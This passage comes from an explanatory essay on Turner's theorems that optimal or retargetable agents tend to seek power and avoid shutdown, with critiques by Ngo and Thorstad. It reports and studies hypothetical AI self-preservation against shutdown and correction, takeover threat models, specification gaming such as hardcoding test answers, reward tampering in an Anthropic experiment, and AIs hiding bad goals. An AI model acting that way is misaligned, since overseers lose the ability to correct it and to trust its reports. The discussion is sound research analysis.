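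Now suppose that goals can depend only on what the robot observes. After shutdown it sees the same blank screen whatever it does, so shutting down leads to only one history. Staying on leads to four, if each sequence of actions looks different. For goals that give the five histories distinct values, four out of five rearrangements of those values favour staying on. Turner told AXRP that the format in which people specify goals therefore matters a great deal.

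POWER is limited because it assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy. For example, one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but Turner thought it wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. The 2021 theorems also require a finite, fully observable environment, and randomness can break the symmetries they rely on.

### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality. They considered any procedure that takes an input, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. The procedure is retargetable if, whenever an input makes it choose from a smaller set of outcomes, rearranging that input makes it choose from a larger set. If there are n separate ways to rearrange inputs like this, at least n times as many inputs lead to the larger set as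 to the smaller one. This answered the 2021 paper's question of whether a million such rearrangements would guarantee a stronger tendency than a single one.

A retargetable procedure can be very simple. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. It isn't optimising anything, but five of the six inputs keep him alive. A procedure that always sends him into the ghost is not retargetable, and the theorem does not apply to it.

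Turner and Tadepalli also considered Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard for AI. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so changing its reward can't make it go elsewhere. Go-Explore explores much better and can probably learn to go after items throughout the level. They therefore speculated that better training methods would be more retargetable and eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. They proved only the mathematical part of this argument, and the main dispute later was whether it has much bearing on trained systems.

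### Turner's case for the work in 2021

A common argument for AI risk relied on Goodhart's law, the idea that optimising a stand-in for what you want will leave you with less of the real thing. Turner thought this explained why a slightly wrong goal would produce worse results, but not why the results would be so bad that everyone dies. Power-seeking could explain that, since even an agent whose goal is nearly right may have a reason to prevent people from correcting it.

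Filan asked why the reward function he actually wanted wouldn't encourage power-seeking too. Turner answered that it might well, because an agent could seek power and use it well. But relatively few goals would lead an agent to use its power for humanity's benefit, so if you learned that an AI was seeking power, you should expect most of the possible outcomes to be catastrophic.

This argument also requires that people lose power when the AI gains it. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking agents disempower others. Filan pointed out that someone who invents the computer and sells it to others gives everyone more power.

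Turner had supervised preliminary work by Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to a fixed amount. They found that the players' combined power is greater than that amount unless each is playing as well as possible against the others. For instance, two bad chess players both have the power to win, because each could play perfectly against the other's mistakes. But Turner had no result for situations where everyone can gain. He expected an AI would mostly have to take power from people, because so many people already compete for power that there are few easy ways left to create more of it. This is plausible, but the theorems don't show it.

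He also wanted to know which premise of the argument a new design could avoid, since understanding exactly why a design is likely to fail horribly helps you build one to which the argument doesn't apply. The result about histories suggested the premise that agents rank outcomes. Convergence seemed to come from that ranking, and without further assumptions it disappeared when an agent graded its actions directly. For this reason he liked approval-directed agents, Paul Christiano's idea for an AI that takes the action it predicts a person would rate most highly.

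Filan suspected that this amounted to ordinary goal pursuit, since people tend to approve of actions that serve their goals. Turner replied that people wouldn't recognise many power-seeking plans as useful, and that other such plans would conflict with their values. He admitted that he had not made a full case for the approach and did not completely endorse it.

The third benefit was clarity. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* praises the theory as a great example of "deconfusion" and calls it more exciting than his work on impact measures. Turner told AXRP that even very good philosophical arguments often skip over details, and that the claim about power could have turned out to be false. It is false under some conditions, and some alignment researchers who had assumed it was true became suspicious of his model in response.

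Turner thought the paper might have significantly shifted a handful of people's views, but that it had not taken anyone from complete disbelief to complete belief. Persuading alignment researchers was not the main aim, because most of them already agreed, though he saw some value in bringing the argument to mainstream conferences. He also said the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's estimate of real-world AI risk, since it is about optimal policies in fully observable environments.

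## 2020 to 2026: objections and Turner's later verdicts

In 2020, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to Turner's focus on optimal policies. In a long exchange of LessWrong comments, he told Turner that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". Turner disagreed at the time but later decided that Ngo was right.

### Ngo's objection

The exchange began with how an agent comes to have goals. Ngo agreed that a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably start to pursue things like its own survival if it were trained on a random reward function. But real training starts with a neural network whose settings are random, and a random reward function would probably leave such a network stuck on some mediocre behaviour, without ever forming anything like a goal. People also choose the reward functions at every stage before the agent becomes highly intelligent,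 so they might end up with capable agents that never learned large-scale ambitions.

Turner accepted that the route through training matters, but he thought researchers should still understand the end point. Ngo answered that the optimal policy in anything like the real world needs infinite computing power and has little to do with competence. A human with the best possible brain for reproduction would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help predict what actual people do. Ngo called an optimal policy a cheat sheet, because having the right answer for every state looks like skill only in very simple cases. He also didn't think researchers had to understand the optimum first. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the computer game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was not going to take over the world.

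Turner pointed out that some training algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy, though he admitted in a footnote that nobody uses those versions for serious work. His better argument was one he had already made for studying relaxed problems, that you learn more by starting with a spherical cow and asking which differences from a real cow matter than by refusing to think about spherical cows. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. He compared Turner's model to a cow with infinite weight, where a model that seemed to predict the cow would roll downhill was really predicting that it would swallow the hill.

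Turner then tried to say which conclusions carry over to real agents. Suppose the laws of physics gave godlike power to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions. Almost every optimal agent would perform it at once, but a real agent would never find the right series. Avoiding shutdown is different, because people can already see that most goals go better if the agent stays on, and a more intelligent agent could see it too. Asking whether a real agent could see the benefit is a sensible test, and it accounts for real agents' limited intelligence. It doesn't address Ngo's last objection, that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the reward functions people might train it on. Perhaps networks easily learn to follow rules and hardly ever learn to plan towards outcomes. Agents like that could do well on almost any reward function without seeking power.

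Turner's later work answered part of this. He had suggested to Ngo studying what a given algorithm achieves on average instead of what the best policy achieves, and the 2022 theorem about retargetable procedures did not assume optimality. A result about the policies that reinforcement learning actually produces was harder to get. Turner called such a result the "unholy grail" and offered a formal criterion, with some preliminary thoughts on where it applies.

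In a note he later added to the exchange, Turner wrote that not listening to Ngo was a serious error and "made my work way less impactful". He still thought the theorems were interesting, but as results about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

### The 2022 retrospective

The list of mistakes that Turner published at the end of his doctorate in 2022 also covers his choice of problems. In the summer of 2019, Filan had advised him to put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner was uncomfortable with the idea because he didn't know where each problem belonged in the picture. He told himself that reading more papers would gradually refine his views. Three years later he called this a rationalisation, since nobody ever feels ready to assemble the whole picture. He had stayed with familiar, clearly bounded work because proving new theorems felt good,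 whether or not they were useful for alignment. He concluded that he should have stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

He noticed this after meeting Quintin Pope, who was asking why neuroscientists don't stimulate the reward systems in their own brains, and whether AI could learn its values in a similar way. Turner gave Pope's line of thinking about a 5 per cent chance of being a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment. In earlier years he would have waited until he could defend every part of it. This time he decided to publicise it quickly, although he expected to look a little silly. He and Pope developed shard theory, which describes people and AIs as having many goals that different situations activate, instead of one fixed objective.

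As Turner grew more hopeful about this work, he became more pessimistic about older approaches, including AUP, although he had no new objections to them. He suspected that he had kept believing they could work because he had nothing better. In the retrospective he calls AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", but by his own account his pessimism owed little to new evidence. The reasons he gave Filan in 2021, about competing firms and inner alignment, support the verdict better.

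He was still proud of much of what he had done. He thought he had worked out why people find things impactful, and he was delighted that preserving one learned objective had made agents cautious in SafeLife. He no longer found instrumental convergence mysterious, as he had in 2019. He had also taught himself to write academic papers, two of which had earned spotlights at NeurIPS.

### Reward and goals

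Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputed the idea, often repeated, that reward is what a trained agent wants. The essay concerns common training methods such as PPO, which use reward to adjust the network, so that a high reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A network can be trained this way without representing the reward at all.

Suppose the robot from the crate example gets a reward for reaching the door. Training makes it more likely to repeat whatever got it there. It might learn to head for doors, head for bright rectangles, or follow the left-hand wall. All three habits could earn the same reward in that room, and none requires the robot to care about reward.

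Turner contrasts this with a "reward optimizer", which would reliably choose the reward over eating a pizza if it could have only one. He did not expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that mainly want reward.

This undermines the usual reading of the power-seeking theorems, which describe what would be optimal under different reward functions. If a trained agent's goal can differ from its reward function, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown need not equal the share of trained agents that would avoid it. Turner has since added a warning to the top of an older post on instrumental convergence that treating reward functions as goals can seriously damage readers' understanding of how AI works.

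When language models began to cheat on their training tasks, people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. In a follow-up essay, he answered that most of this cheating is specification gaming, in which the AI finds an unintended way to score well. A model might write the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem. This differs from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. Anthropic had tested for one form of reward-seeking by nudging Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

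But Turner withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so it could hardly come to value reward. Language models, however, have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. For this and other reasons, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

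### The verdicts of October 2024

Turner reviewed both projects again in October 2024. He had once expected a longer path to AGI, through real-world robotics and agents that learn by competing in simulated games. Instead, AI had learned language and general concepts first, which made his old examples seem quaint to him. A robot run by a language model would be unlikely to take a request to clean the room so literally that it broke the vases to save time, though it might still break one because it failed to predict what its arm would do.

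Turner wrote that the work on low impact had not yet mattered for AGI. He could imagine using AUP to train language-model agents to check with him before highly impactful actions, but added that asking them to might be enough. Asking is simpler but relies on the agent following instructions, and an impact measure is most useful when the agent's instructions or training have gone wrong. Researchers still build on the AUP formula. For example, the 2026 method adjusts λ while a system runs.

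The power-seeking papers troubled him more. He had proved 281 theorems in his thesis and was proud of how the formal definitions captured meaningful concepts. But the papers treated reward as the agent's goal, which he now saw as typical of the confusion on LessWrong around 2018. He sometimes imagined retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to stop it from potentially misleading people into thinking that optimal policies help predict what reinforcement learning will produce. He objected to how people apply the theorems and did not question the proofs. Since 2022, he had become slightly less critical of AUP but much more critical of the theory of power.

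### Which plan an AI picks

In a 2026 article, Turner argued against people who thought instrumental convergence let them predict danger without knowing anything about the AI. Zack Davis had said that convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology. Rob Bensinger had set out a fuller version in 2023, in which the danger comes from the task itself. He considered a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and known only to achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He expected that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

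Turner replied that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Bensinger's claim, which Turner named success-conditioned convergence, is about most of the plans that achieve one difficult goal. Turner argued that both claims depend on the AI's psychology, by which he means anything that affects how it computes its next action.

The argument separates the available plans from the procedure that picks one. A procedure might pick the plan most likely to succeed, or it might first discard every unsafe plan. Suppose the plan most likely to succeed has a 90 per cent chance and is dangerous, while the best safe plan has a 70 per cent chance. The 20-point gap, called the "alignment tax", is a fact about the world, but whether the AI accepts the lower chance depends on how it picks plans. The danger would come from attempting the task at all if no safe plan could work, and entirely from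 the AI if a safe plan worked as well as any other.

Drawing plans at random doesn't avoid this problem, because a random draw is also a procedure, and an AI with an aversion to lying would choose different plans from one that hates people. Turner left open a weaker conjecture that optimising an AI hard for success might, by default, produce a procedure that picks dangerous plans, largely because so many of the available plans are unsafe.

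The best reply in the comments compares this with two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. If you close the door, you won't trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on the left, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. (With only 10,000 particles, 55 per cent is already ten standard deviations from an even split.) In principle, you could track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but that doesn't make the first explanation a bad one. Similarly, if most programs that achieve some ambitious task would kill everyone, that might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI would do so, even though someone could in principle build an AI that chooses differently.

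Turner still thought it wrong to blame the set of programs rather than the way people draw from it. The commenter had no firm view on whether AI resembles the gas, and the dispute depends on this. Counting works for the gas because closing a door doesn't sort the particles. Developers do sort, since training selects some behaviours over others. The number of dangerous plans is a good reason to worry if training mostly selects for success and hardly distinguishes safe successes from dangerous ones, but it matters much less if training distinguishes them well.

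### Thorstad's criticisms

In a 2026 paper, Thorstad compares the theorems with the conclusion many people want to draw from them, that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He argues that even if power would be useful to AIs, people would also have to show that AIs would want it enough to disempower everyone else for it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

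His first criticism, premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different step of the argument. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the AI would try. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that farsighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion using decision theory. In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, he argued that agents with random desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and he thought the three biases he did find supported the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's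 options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Turner had conceded much of this by 2021. That year, he and his co-authors said they did not yet understand when power-seeking agents disempower others. A defender can add that people may not need a theorem for this step if they have other evidence that AIs will compete with them for resources, but the argument then depends on that evidence.

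Thorstad uses Dreamland, his large network of harmless states made up of dreams about sheep, to ask whether the threat would last. If most goals favour entering Dreamland, designers can remove the threat by building it. A defender could reply that an agent would see little difference between those states, and could count only the differences the agent might plausibly care about. The world the agent can reach by avoiding shutdown surely has more of those than Dreamland does. But this reply assumes something about what the agent cares about, and Turner said in 2026 that every convergence claim needs an assumption of that kind.

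The third criticism is the most damaging. The theorems are about rearranging an agent's values among the possible outcomes, but an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would prefer robbery, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them favour a crime. The numbers are the same as for the robot with three rooms and an off switch, but they don't show that Thorstad had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal.

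In his revisions, Turner concedes nearly all of this, since he no longer thinks that counting reward functions predicts what trained agents will do. An earlier version of the criticism, in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), was even closer to Turner's own. Thorstad distinguished between what training rewards an agent for and what the agent learns to pursue. He also complained that the theorems treat agents as wise enough to defeat humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning.

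One answer is to include training in the model. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. These goals assign the same rewards in training but can differ in situations that never came up there. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, when given a choice in a new situation between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

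This is an improvement because it no longer treats the training reward as the whole of the agent's goal. It still assumes that the agent learns a goal of the right kind, and how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown depends on how likely each compatible goal is. Thorstad can reply that training may favour decent goals even where the rewards don't determine which goal the agent learns.

Thorstad has some evidence that language models at least understand what decent goals are. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would consider this. It said no, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. Turner's 2024 remarks about vases support the same conclusion. But a single answer shows only that the model can state the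 right reasons, not what it would do if it had the means to act. Thorstad also acknowledges the worry that a system with bad goals would have an incentive to hide them.

Neither this conversation nor Anthropic's experiment on reward tampering tests the theorems. The theorems are proved, so an experiment could only test whether real models meet their conditions. A model resisting shutdown during one task would show that the behaviour can occur, but not that Turner's explanation is right. A better test would give the same model many goals, vary how many outcomes remain open after each choice, and measure whether it resists shutdown more often when staying on leaves more outcomes open.
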